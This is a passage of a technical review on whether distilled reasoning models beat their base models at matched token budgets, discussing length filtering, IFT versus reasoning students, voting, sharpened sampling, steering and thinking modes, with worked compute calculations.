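The student leads by about 2 points and uses slightly more tokens, though rounding in the published figures could shift each accuracy by about 0.7 points and each token count by about 85. The student came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so neither model is the other's base. The Qwen model in this comparison also had help from a separate 8B scoring model, which chose between its two answers.

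The student's 95% is probably too high, because Artola Velasco and colleagues discarded every student output longer than 2,048 tokens, as well as those with almost no reasoning. They kept 58.5% of the outputs on GSM8K. A student tends to write more when a problem is hard or its first attempt has failed, so the discarded long outputs were probably wrong more often than the rest. The average token count also excludes these outputs, although a user would have to pay for them. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may inflate accuracy.

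Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same effect when they resampled s1-32B until its trace fit a length limit. Accuracy on AIME was higher under a strict limit than a loose one, apparently because the short traces were those that had taken the right approach from the start. The strictest limit, 3,500 tokens, required an average of 655 tries per accepted answer. Counting only the accepted answers overstates the model's accuracy and greatly understates the compute it used.

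A simple calculation shows how easily the filter could reverse the result on GSM8K. Suppose the student got 95% of its kept outputs right and the 58.5% share applies to it. To match Qwen's 93% over all its outputs, it would need to get x of the discarded ones right, where

0.585 × 95 + 0.415x = 93

This gives x = 90%. If the student got fewer than 90% of the discarded outputs right, it would score below Qwen's best of two, and its true average length would probably be well above 1,290 tokens too. Artola Velasco and colleagues also sorted the outputs into five groups by length. The 95% comes from one of these groups, and a user can't request an output from a particular group.

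On harder tests, the filter leaves few outputs to compare. It kept 11.1% of the students' outputs on GPQA and 3.1% on AIME.

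## Students trained on short and long answers from the same teacher

A student trained on a teacher's long reasoning traces could have learned some of the same facts and methods from the teacher's short answers. Comparing the student with its base model therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the long reasoning itself.

In *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025), Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained two students from each base model, one on short answers and one on reasoning traces. They revised the paper in 2026 under the title *Scale or Reason?*, with 18 benchmarks instead of 12 and narrower claims. They compare a long answer with a short answer from a larger model, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues used the extra compute to draw more samples from the base model.

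### One teacher in two modes

The teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. It answered about 1.6 million prompts twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. About 1.3 million of the prompts covered general knowledge, common sense, programming and mathematics, and the other 300,000 covered only mathematics.

One of the prompts asks for the number of integer solutions to xyz = 2003. Since 2003 is prime, one of the three numbers must be 2003 or −2003 and the other two must be 1 or −1. The large number can be in any of three positions, and four combinations of signs give a positive product, so there are 12 solutions. The teacher reached 12 in both modes, but its short answer has 2,806 characters and its reasoning answer has 26,747.

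The students started from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. IFT students learned from the short answers and reasoning students from the long ones. Each student made a single pass over its data, with no reinforcement learning. Boizard and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each model size and answer format.

Two students of the same size share their starting weights, teacher and prompts. If the reasoning student scores higher, a good teacher can't be the only reason.

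*Scale or Reason?* describes the format of the training answers as the only variable, which is slightly too strong. The reasoning student also trained on many more tokens. If the teacher is right more often with its reasoning mode on, which is likely on hard problems, the reasoning student also saw more correct final answers.

The original 12 benchmarks form four groups of three: general multiple choice, general open-ended tasks, multiple-choice mathematics and open-ended mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME). A separate language model graded the answers by comparing the end of each one with the answer key. The base models, unlike the students, also had three worked examples in the prompt. These precautions should reduce the formatting problems that raw checkpoints had in Hu and colleagues' tests.

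### Accuracy at the same size

After training on the general prompts, the reasoning students did better overall than the IFT students. On both kinds of mathematics and on general open-ended tasks, a 3B reasoning student matched or came close to a 14B IFT student. The benefit was less consistent on general multiple choice, where IFT students below 1.5B parameters remained competitive.

The benefit also depended on size when the students trained only on mathematics. On mathematical tests, the reasoning students outperformed the students trained on short answers from about 1.5 billion parameters. Outside mathematics, they needed at least 7 billion to do so on multiple-choice tests and 14 billion on open-ended tasks. Small students may not be able to apply what they learn from mathematical traces to other subjects.

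Boizard and colleagues trained students on general traces and then on mathematical ones. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, performed worse on all tasks after the second stage, while students with at least 1.5 billion parameters got their best mathematics results from this sequence. But Phi-4-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, became worse after training on small trace sets, so size alone doesn't determine whether traces help.

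These results partly resolve the question left open by comparisons with the base model. On most tasks, training on long traces helps the student more than training on short answers from the same teacher. But the reasoning student writes far more per question than the IFT student, so its lead could come from the extra tokens.

### Three billion parameters against fourteen

A reasoning student used about 7 times as much compute per question as an IFT student of the same size on open-ended tasks, and 10 to 15 times as much on general multiple-choice tasks. Boizard and colleagues measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a count of arithmetic operations that can be compared across models of different sizes.

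The compute for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's parameters times the tokens it processes. If an IFT answer counts as one unit of length, a 3B reasoning student on an open-ended task costs

3 × 7 = 21

and a 14B IFT student costs

14 × 1 = 14

The 14B IFT student uses a third less compute than the 3B reasoning student and is about as accurate on several task groups. The 3B student would use less compute only if reasoning multiplied its compute by less than 14/3, or about 4.7. On general multiple choice, the 3B reasoning student uses 30 to 45 units of compute, two to three times as much as the 14B IFT student, for a smaller gain in accuracy.

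The calculation assumes that IFT students of all sizes write equally long answers. Larger students actually write somewhat shorter ones, so the compute for the 14B IFT student should be slightly below 14.

As models grow, reasoning answers generally shorten a little faster than IFT answers. Boizard and colleagues fitted inference compute as a power of model size. The exponent was about 0.10 lower for reasoning students on every task group except general multiple choice, where the ratio of reasoning compute to IFT compute rises with size. Between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, a 28-fold increase, a difference of 0.10 lowers that ratio by a factor of 28^0.10 = 1.4. If reasoning multiplies compute by 7 at 3 billion parameters, it does so by about 8.4 at 0.5 billion and 6.0 at 14 billion.

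FLOP counts don't include memory. The weights of a 14B model take up almost five times as much space as those of a 3B model. If a user's device can hold only the 3B model, the 3B reasoning student may be the only way to reach the accuracy of a 14B IFT student, and the relevant comparison is with several answers from the 3B IFT student.

### Where reasoning reaches the frontier

Boizard and colleagues plotted accuracy against inference FLOPs and marked the Pareto frontier. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that IFT students are always on the frontier and that reasoning students approach it as they get larger, most clearly above 7 billion parameters. *Scale or Reason?* puts IFT on or near the frontier in most configurations and restricts reasoning to open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above.

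Reasoning suits open-ended tasks because it improves accuracy more and increases inference compute less than it does on other tasks. As model size increases, the IFT students' scores level off earlier, so a larger reasoning student can reach scores that no IFT student reaches.

The range of model sizes also affects which students are on the frontier. The table extends the calculation above to all ten students, in the same units. The compute figures are approximate because the calculation uses the same multiplier at every size.

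| Parameters (billions) | IFT student | Reasoning student, open-ended | Reasoning student, general multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 to 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 15 to 22.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 30 to 45 |
| 7 | 7 | 49 | 70 to 105 |
| 14 | 14 | 98 | 140 to 210 |

It is not very surprising that IFT students are on the frontier at low inference compute, because few reasoning students use so little. The three smallest IFT students use less than every reasoning student, so no reasoning student can displace them. On open-ended tasks, the 7B IFT student would lose its place only if the 0.5B reasoning student were at least as accurate, and the 14B IFT student only if the 0.5B or 1.5B reasoning student were.

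On open-ended tasks, the 3B, 7B and 14B reasoning students all use more inference compute than the largest IFT student. To reach the frontier, each must score higher than every student that uses less compute. The 3B reasoning student scores about the same as the 14B IFT student, so its place on the frontier is doubtful, while a 7B reasoning student can score clearly higher. That would explain why the threshold is 7 billion parameters.

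Qwen2.5 also comes in a 32B size. An IFT student of that size would use about 32 units of inference compute, compared with 49 for the 7B reasoning student. If it scored at least as high, the 7B reasoning student would no longer be on the frontier.

Boizard and colleagues estimated how the accuracy of larger models would develop by fitting a curve that levels off,

f(x) = α + β(1 − exp(−γx^δ))

where x is the compute per answer and f(x) the accuracy. The curve starts at α with no compute and approaches α + β, which they did not allow to exceed the teacher's accuracy. The constants γ and δ determine how quickly it gets there. With four constants and only five student sizes, the data leave the height of the IFT ceiling uncertain. Boizard and colleagues say that models above 14 billion parameters would be needed to confirm the advantage of reasoning at larger scales.

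The result for small students is better supported because models of both types were measured at similar compute. A user with a compute budget of 14 units for an open-ended task can choose between a 14B IFT student and a 1.5B reasoning student, and the IFT student does better on most of the tasks tested.

### Long answers that fail

The reasoning students used much of their compute on wrong answers. Boizard and colleagues found a strong correlation between answer length and error rate. Hard problems probably cause both the longer answers and the errors.

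The researchers tested whether stopping long answers early would save compute without losing much accuracy. For each student, they tried limits at several points in the distribution of its answer lengths and abandoned any answer that reached the limit. This reduced compute, but accuracy fell so much that the shortened configurations dropped below the frontier, evidently because some of the abandoned answers would have been correct.

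When Boizard and colleagues raised the students' limit from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens, scores improved on some mathematical tests. The standard limit had lowered the reasoning students' scores on those tests, but it had also limited the compute they used. A comparison at the higher limit would have to account for the extra tokens as well as the extra correct answers.

### The cost of training, and mixtures of both formats

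Long answers also take more compute to train on, because the student processes every token. In the first version of the paper, IFT students were on the frontier of accuracy against training FLOPs for all task groups. At larger sizes, students trained with at least 25% reasoning data were also on the frontier.

The cost of a mixture is easy to estimate. If reasoning answers are L times as long as short ones and a share s of the prompts comes with reasoning answers, training costs

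1 + s(L − 1)

times as much as training on short answers alone. *Scale or Reason?* gives a range of 5 to 20 for L. With L = 10, a mixture with 25% reasoning data costs 3.25 times as much as IFT, a 50% mixture 5.5 times and pure reasoning data 10 times. A 3B student trained on the 25% mixture would then need about 10 units of training compute, compared with 14 for a 14B IFT student and 30 for a 3B student trained only on traces. These figures ignore the prompts, which add the same number of tokens in both formats, and the compute the teacher used to write its answers.

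Boizard and colleagues combined the formats in two ways. In one, sequential training, the student learned from the short answers first and the reasoning answers afterwards. According to *Scale or Reason?*, a sequential mixture with 25 to 50% reasoning data captures most of the gain in accuracy with far less compute. In the paper's first version, starting with short answers didn't raise accuracy above that of pure reasoning training.

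The best share of reasoning data depends on the task. Accuracy stopped rising at 25% reasoning data on general multiple-choice questions and at 75% on multiple-choice mathematics. On open-ended tasks, accuracy kept rising until the training data was all reasoning data, most clearly in mathematics, so a developer who cares mainly about hard open-ended problems would lose some accuracy by using a mixture.

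Mixed training, in which the student saw both formats from the start, is more directly relevant to inference compute. With 25 to 50% reasoning data, students did significantly better in mathematics than those trained only on IFT data, and their answers stayed concise. Above 50%, they abruptly switched to long answers.

Longer answers can explain little of the gain at 25 to 50%, at least on average. Training on the traces may have improved these students' short answers too. But an average can hide a few very long answers among many short ones, so a student that reasons at length only on the hardest problems would produce the same pattern. Accuracy also varied a lot from one mixture to the next, especially on general open-ended tasks, so Boizard and colleagues used sequential training for their remaining experiments.

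Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They took students trained on general reasoning traces and trained them further on short mathematical answers. These students did at best about as well as students given two rounds of IFT, and the smaller ones often did worse. If the traces had given them much knowledge they could use in short answers, they should have kept some of their lead. The lead may depend on writing at length, or the second round of training may have overwritten what the first taught. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

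### The missing vote

Neither version of the paper tests voting over several answers from an IFT student. Each student gives one answer per question, so the only way to use more compute on short answers is to use a larger model. The experiment therefore compares reasoning with model size, and it remains open how one reasoning answer compares with several IFT answers.

Voting over several answers from an IFT student could fill the part of the plot that has no IFT results. On open-ended tasks, one answer from the 14B reasoning student uses about as much compute as seven from the 14B IFT student, or slightly fewer if the ratio between the two falls with model size. One answer from the 7B reasoning student uses enough compute for three from the 14B IFT student or seven from the 7B one. None of these configurations requires a larger model than those already trained.

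Adding results for voting over several answers from IFT students could only weaken the case for reasoning. An IFT student that is on the inference frontier with a single answer stays there unless voting lets a smaller IFT student beat it at the same inference compute. A reasoning student could also lose its place to an IFT student with voting. The reasoning students most at risk are those with at least 7 billion parameters, which are the only ones on the frontier.

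Voting would probably improve accuracy more on GSM8K, where 7B and 14B models are often right, than on AIME. On general multiple-choice questions, the compute budget allows 10 to 15 votes, and voting would have to match only a small gain from reasoning.

Voting doesn't work on IFEval, one of the general open-ended tests, because good responses to the same instruction can be worded entirely differently. But a short program can check many of the instructions' explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. An IFT student could therefore write seven responses and return one that passes, much as a program could pick out correct expressions in Game of 24.

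Other researchers could run these tests without training any models. Boizard and colleagues have released reasoning students with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the model card *Qwen2.5 7B ift* (2025) describes a released 7B IFT student. On open-ended tasks, seven answers from that student would take about as much compute as one from the 7B reasoning student. Both students have the same starting weights and the same teacher.

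## Letting the base model write more before it answers

Majority voting and best-of-n split the token budget among short, independent answers. The base model could instead use the whole budget to reason at length before giving one answer. The ceilings for the 920-trace student's base model don't cover this case.

Several methods get a base model to write more before it answers, without changing its weights. Most of the experiments compare the base model with one trained by reinforcement learning rather than with a distilled student. A base model that matches the reinforcement-learned model may still fall short of the distilled one, since Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at producing answers its base model could already find.

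### Worked examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to put problems solved with long reasoning in the prompt and let the base model continue in the same style. Wang and colleagues count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so under their measure every token in the examples counts towards the budget. On AIME 2024, the 920-trace student averaged 13,975 tokens per answer. A single worked example of that length would use up the whole budget before the base model wrote anything. Three such examples and an equally long answer would take 55,900 tokens, four times the student's budget.

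A developer who uses the same examples for every problem can process them once and store the result. Over 1,000 problems, processing the three examples averages only 42 tokens per problem. The examples still add compute to each answer, because the model uses the stored result for every token it writes.

If the examples are traces from the student's teacher, the base model gets the teacher's reasoning too, through the prompt instead of through training. If it then matched the student, that would show that the weights didn't have to change, but not that the traces were unnecessary.

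### Forcing "Alright" and "Wait"

A prompt can be as short as one word. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in the answers of Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw pretrained checkpoint, to see how much of the gain from reinforcement learning they could reproduce. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers to each and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The base model averaged 3,248 tokens per answer and the version they had trained by reinforcement learning averaged 6,504, so one trained answer uses about as many tokens as two base answers. The scores are in percent.

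| Setting | Single answer | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The trained model consistently opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", which adds one token, recovered about a third of the gain from training.

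Forcing the base model to write "Wait" lowered its accuracy instead. The rule in the table inserted the word when the model was about to start a new section after a formula, and it cut accuracy by more than half. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens, and accuracy was 6.3%. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word 5.7 times per answer on average. Pausing evidently helps only when the model has something to check. These rules interrupt the base model mid-answer, whereas budget forcing adds "Wait" when a model tries to stop, so we can't tell from these results whether budget forcing would help an untrained base model.

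For the fourth row, Zhang and colleagues ran both models side by side and used the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's. The answers grew to 6,217 tokens and recovered 90% of the gain, although the base model wrote about 96% of the text. The base model can apparently sustain a longer answer if another model chooses a few of the tokens. But the trained model had to run at every step to make those choices.

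Voting recovered less and used far more tokens. Averaged over the four years, a vote over 16 answers from the base model scored 16.7%. It used eight times as many tokens as a single answer from the trained model, which scored 19.3%.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Another method asks the base model to revise parts of its answer and keeps the revisions it considers likely. A language model assigns a probability p(x) to every possible answer x, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers from a sharpened version of this distribution, in which each answer has a weight of

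p(x)^α

With α = 4, the value in their main experiments, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first beginning leads to a single complete answer with probability 0.4, while the second leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. Low-temperature sampling weights the beginnings by their total probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, each raised to the power α, so with α = 4 it picks the first only 16% of the time. The sharpened distribution applies the power to complete answers, which gives the first beginning a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the second 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so it picks the first 84% of the time. This helps if a beginning that leads to one likely answer is right more often than one that leads to several less likely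 answers.

Computing the sharpened probabilities directly would require adding up the weights of all possible answers. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only the ratios between weights are known:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before it and has the base model write the rest again.
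3. It either accepts the new version or goes back to the old one.
4. After ten such attempts, the base model adds the next block, and the attempts start again over the whole text.

If x is the old version and x′ the new one, the algorithm accepts x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)}

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The second ratio corrects for the fact that the base model proposes likely endings more often to begin with. If it rewrites at its ordinary temperature and the two versions are equally long, the expression reduces to min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^(α−1)}. A likelier ending always replaces the old one, and an ending half as likely replaces it one time in eight. Karan and Du rewrite at a lower temperature, which changes q but not the principle. The procedure needs no answer key or scoring model.

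The method needs many tokens. Karan and Du estimate that an answer of T tokens, written in blocks of B tokens with N attempts per block, takes NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, where N was 10, B was 192 and the final answers averaged 679 tokens, this gives 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) = 8.84. The formula is an approximation for answers with many blocks, and its estimate is too low here. An answer of 679 tokens takes four blocks, and each attempt rewrites half of the existing text on average, so the attempts add up to about 10 × (96 + 192 + 288 + 340) = 9,160 tokens. Including the tokens in the first draft, the method uses about 14.5 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

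The next table gives their MATH-500 scores in percent. The first two models are raw checkpoints and the third is instruction-tuned.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 | 40.0 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 | 47.8 |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 | 50.8 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

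For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained and uses no extra tokens. The rewriting adds the other 5.8. The results don't include majority voting, which could have generated at least eight separate answers with the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which best-of-n recovered most of the benefit of sharpened sampling.

Karan and Du did not test a distilled student, but they tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model of DeepSeek's 7B student, so their results can be roughly compared with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek reported that the student scored 92.8% on MATH-500 with one answer per problem, 18 points more than the base model scored with sharpened sampling. Karan and Du estimate that a sharpened answer takes about 6,000 tokens. The 920-trace student averaged 4,239 tokens on this test, and if DeepSeek's 7B student uses about as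 many, the base model scored far lower despite using more tokens. The scores come from different laboratories, but differences in settings are unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

Sharpened sampling also doesn't make the base model's reasoning much longer. The final answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. Most of the tokens go into versions that the algorithm discards, and the base model can't refer to a discarded version when it writes the next one.

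On AIME, where longer reasoning should matter more, the method gained little. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 10.0% and 9.6% for ordinary sampling. Taking the most likely token at every step gave 16.7% and 13.3%. The share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

We can compare sharpened sampling with voting at a similar token budget. Zhang and colleagues used 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, so Karan and Du's formula gives about 16 times the tokens of ordinary sampling if the answers were as long as the base model's usual ones. Sharpened sampling averaged 11.7% across AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. A vote over 16 ordinary answers averaged 21.7%, with 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 26.7% on AIME 2025. The gap is six problems out of 60, so its size is uncertain, but these results show no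 sign that sharpened sampling beats voting.

Later variants are designed to save tokens by rewriting where it is most likely to matter. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) skips blocks in which the base model was confident throughout. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, starts rewriting at points where the model was uncertain about the next token.

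### Steering a base model towards its student

Steering changes the base model's internal activity while it writes. It is the only one of these methods with a direct comparison to distillation. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested it against four of DeepSeek's distilled models, as well as models trained by reinforcement learning. The figures here are from the version of the paper published in 2026.

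They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, according to the model's internal activity. For each kind, they then looked for a direction in the base model's activity that makes such a step more likely. The base model generates every token of the answer, while the reasoning model processes the same text. If the two models predict different next tokens, they use the reasoning model's activity to determine which kind of step is due and shift the base model's activity in the corresponding direction.

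Venhoff and colleagues measured the share of the gap that steering closes,

(steered − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives their MATH-500 results in percent. The ORZ models come from the same reinforcement learning project as the ORZ-32B in Hu and colleagues' comparison. All the base models are raw checkpoints.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
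|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek's 8B student | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek's 14B student | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek's 32B student | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |

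Across three mathematics tests, steering closed 76% of the gap between the base models and those trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report that it closed 11% of the gap for distilled models, but the four distilled pairs in their table average 8.5%. The 11% figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

Venhoff and colleagues explain this by arguing that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new kinds of step. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation raises the pass@k curve. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to find the right directions in the distilled students' base models. They also limited all answers to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for steering to produce traces as long as a student's.

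The reported student scores are hard to explain given the limit of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek's 32B student scored 97.5%, although DeepSeek itself measured 94.3% with up to 32,768 tokens. The 1.5B student scored 93.4%, compared with 83.9% in DeepSeek's own test. A language model graded the answers, and it may have accepted some that DeepSeek's grader would have rejected. The main contrast holds either way, because using DeepSeek's score for the 32B student raises the share of the gap closed only from 15% to 16%.

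Steering has a drawback as a baseline for a user because it requires running the student alongside its base model. Anyone who can steer this way already has the student and could just use its answers.

### Why many short answers may not replace a long one

In most of these experiments, the base model doesn't reach the distilled model's level, but it also rarely gets to write a long chain of reasoning. Theory suggests that this could be a serious handicap on some problems. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it writes the next token. A calculation that needs more has to go through the written text, where later steps can use earlier results. Sampling more independent answers doesn't provide this, because one answer can't use the results of another.

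In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a vote over many shorter ones, using a puzzle about networks. The model gets a list of links between numbered points, in random order. The links form two separate networks, and the model has to decide which of two target points is in the same network as a given starting point. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the paper proves that one chain can solve the puzzle if its length can grow as a power of the number of points, but that a vote over chains of fixed length does no better than chance on large puzzles, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the number of points.

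In a simplified model of the puzzle, each step of reasoning may look up the neighbours of one point, and each part of the network is a single path of length L. Then L − 1 lookups are always enough to solve the puzzle, while a chain with (L − 2)/2 or fewer is right exactly half the time. For L = 10, nine lookups solve the puzzle and four do no better than guessing. Taking a majority vote over chains this short therefore doesn't improve accuracy.

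With forks in the network, a short chain can succeed by luck. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models from scratch on networks in which each fork offers a short route, a long route and a dead end. One model learned from examples that went straight to the target, another from examples that searched, ran into dead ends and backtracked. They gave both the same number of training tokens. The first model couldn't tell the routes apart in advance, so it had to guess at every fork. With d forks, its chance of finding the short route throughout is

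1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

because it has three ways to go at the first fork and four at each later one, where the long route also leads back. For five forks, the chance is 1 in 768. Even with a checker that recognises a valid route, the first model would need about 1,770 attempts to succeed 90% of the time. Those attempts would list some 28,000 points, while a full search visits at most 51. Each further fork multiplies the number of short attempts by four but adds only ten points to the search. The model that had learned to search solved the five-fork puzzle every time.

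Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested three large reasoning models, including s1-32B and DeepSeek's 32B student, on a two-fork version of the task. The models needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described how they would proceed. With fewer tokens, adding votes barely helped. The test didn't include the students' base models.

Unlike the maze, much of AIME 2024 doesn't need a long chain. The base model of the 920-trace student solved 46.9% of the problems at least once in eight short answers. Longer chains also help only up to a point. Once the chains were long enough for the puzzle, Mirtaheri and colleagues gained more from adding chains than from lengthening them. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions take longer traces, but that among the traces for one question,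 the shorter ones are more often right. A problem seems to require a minimum amount of sequential work, and length beyond that is more likely to be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

### Nineteen steps out of twenty

An arithmetic experiment separates the ability to do each step from the habit of writing enough steps. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) gave a small model expressions to evaluate modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Each written step works out one operation, so (3 + 4) × 5 − 2 becomes 7 × 5 − 2, then 2 − 2 (since 35 leaves a remainder of 2), and finally 0.

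The test expressions had 20 operations. Gai and colleagues trained versions of the model to write only the first L steps and then give the answer, so a version with L = 12 had to do the last eight operations without writing them down. Accuracy rose with L and jumped between L = 18 and L = 19, so the model could evidently do one operation without writing it down, but not two.

They then ran each version in a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly. The scaffold sampled 16 proposals for the next step, kept a correct one, and went back a step if none was correct. With the scaffold, accuracy was high at every L. A model that had learned to write only a few steps could therefore produce the remaining ones when made to continue. With L at 19 or 20, the model did equally well without the scaffold.

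The scaffold had an unfair advantage because it checked every proposal against the true solution, which is oracle selection at each step. The result still shows how short answers can make a base model lose to its student. If the base model voted over answers with only 12 written steps for a 20-step problem, it would have to guess the last eight operations in every answer. A student that wrote all 20 steps would win easily, even if the two were equally good at arithmetic. A base model that loses a token-matched vote may therefore lack length rather than skill. The vote still measures how useful its short answers are in practice, but testing whether distillation taught the student better reasoning or only longer reasoning requires a base model that can also write at length.

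### Base models with a thinking mode

Some recent models can reason at length before any distillation. The released Qwen3 models have the same switchable thinking mode as the teacher in Boizard and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3's developers trained them to reason this way, unlike the raw Qwen3-4B-Base in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If someone fine-tunes such a model on another model's traces, the base model has two scores from the same weights, one with thinking on and one with it off.

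A base model's scores with thinking on and off can differ by as much as the gain that a distillation paper reports. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning thinking on improves the score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by 24.1%, apparently meaning percentage points, and uses about 4.5 times as many tokens. Suppose a student made from this model scores 15 points higher than the base model with thinking off. A table with only that comparison would make the distillation look successful. But with thinking on, the base model would score about 9 points higher than the student, so the fine-tuning would have made the model worse at reasoning.

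The right baseline for judging the training is the base model with thinking on, because it then uses its tokens the same way the student does. If their answers are about equally long, the token ratio is close to 1 and single answers can be compared directly, without voting. In the split from the start of the report, the score with thinking on stands for A_B(L_S) and the score with thinking off for A_B(L_B). The base model gains the 24.1 points between them from extra tokens, without new training.

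The score with thinking off is still useful to anyone who needs short answers, and it can be a baseline for voting over four or five such answers. The distilled model should run in the mode and prompt format it was trained on, since a mismatch could lower its score regardless of how well it reasons.

Gai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, which solved about 31% of a set of competition problems when answering each once. A scaffold that had the model write 64 solutions and then combine them in stages, using 85 calls in all, reached 43.6%. A student trained from the same model on transcripts of such runs levelled off near 36%, a gain of about 5 points over the non-thinking mode. If the base model scored higher than 36% with one ordinary trace and thinking on, the student would be less accurate than its own base model in that mode.

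Further training can also make a thinking model's answers shorter. Zeng, Hua and colleagues used reinforcement learning to discourage redundant tokens in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over four mathematics tests, its answers shrank from 6,252 to 2,313 tokens on average, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. Part of that gain may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, since the original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME 2025 and must often have reached the limit. The token ratio is 0.37, so at equal budget the trained model can write about 2.7 answers for each one from the original.

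## Large models with and without reasoning at equal tokens

The comparisons in this section are between large models that reason at length and large models that answer directly, rather than between a distilled student and its base model. They are relevant because both kinds of comparison can confound the effects of training with those of token use.

### Claude and DeepSeek on three mathematics tests

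*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, compared two pairs of models at equal tokens: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same underlying network. It measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k answers matches the answer key, for all the models.

The ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models on MATH-500. The reasoning models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was wider on AIME 2025. The paper shows these scores only in plots, without giving the numbers. In the version published at NeurIPS, Shojaee and colleagues say only that the gap "slightly widens" on AIME 2024.

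The Claude pair is easier to interpret because both modes belong to one model. If thinking mode does better at equal tokens, one long trace was a better use of the tokens than several short answers. R1 had further training that V3 did not, so a gap between those two could come from the longer reasoning or from the extra training.

A user might do better with one kind of model than the other even if both have equal pass@k on MATH-500. On the same test, Kim and colleagues found that voting failed to select many right answers that their 1.5B base model had produced.

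Shojaee and colleagues offer two explanations for the widening gap:

- **Harder problems:** the newer tests may need more elaborate reasoning, which only the thinking models can supply.
- **Leaked problems:** the older tests may have been in the training data. A model can recall a memorised answer in a few tokens, so an ordinary model with many short attempts would do well on those tests and lose its advantage on a new one.

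They point out that people scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models scored lower. This is only weak evidence of leakage, because different people took the two exams and a problem that is easy for people may be hard for a model.

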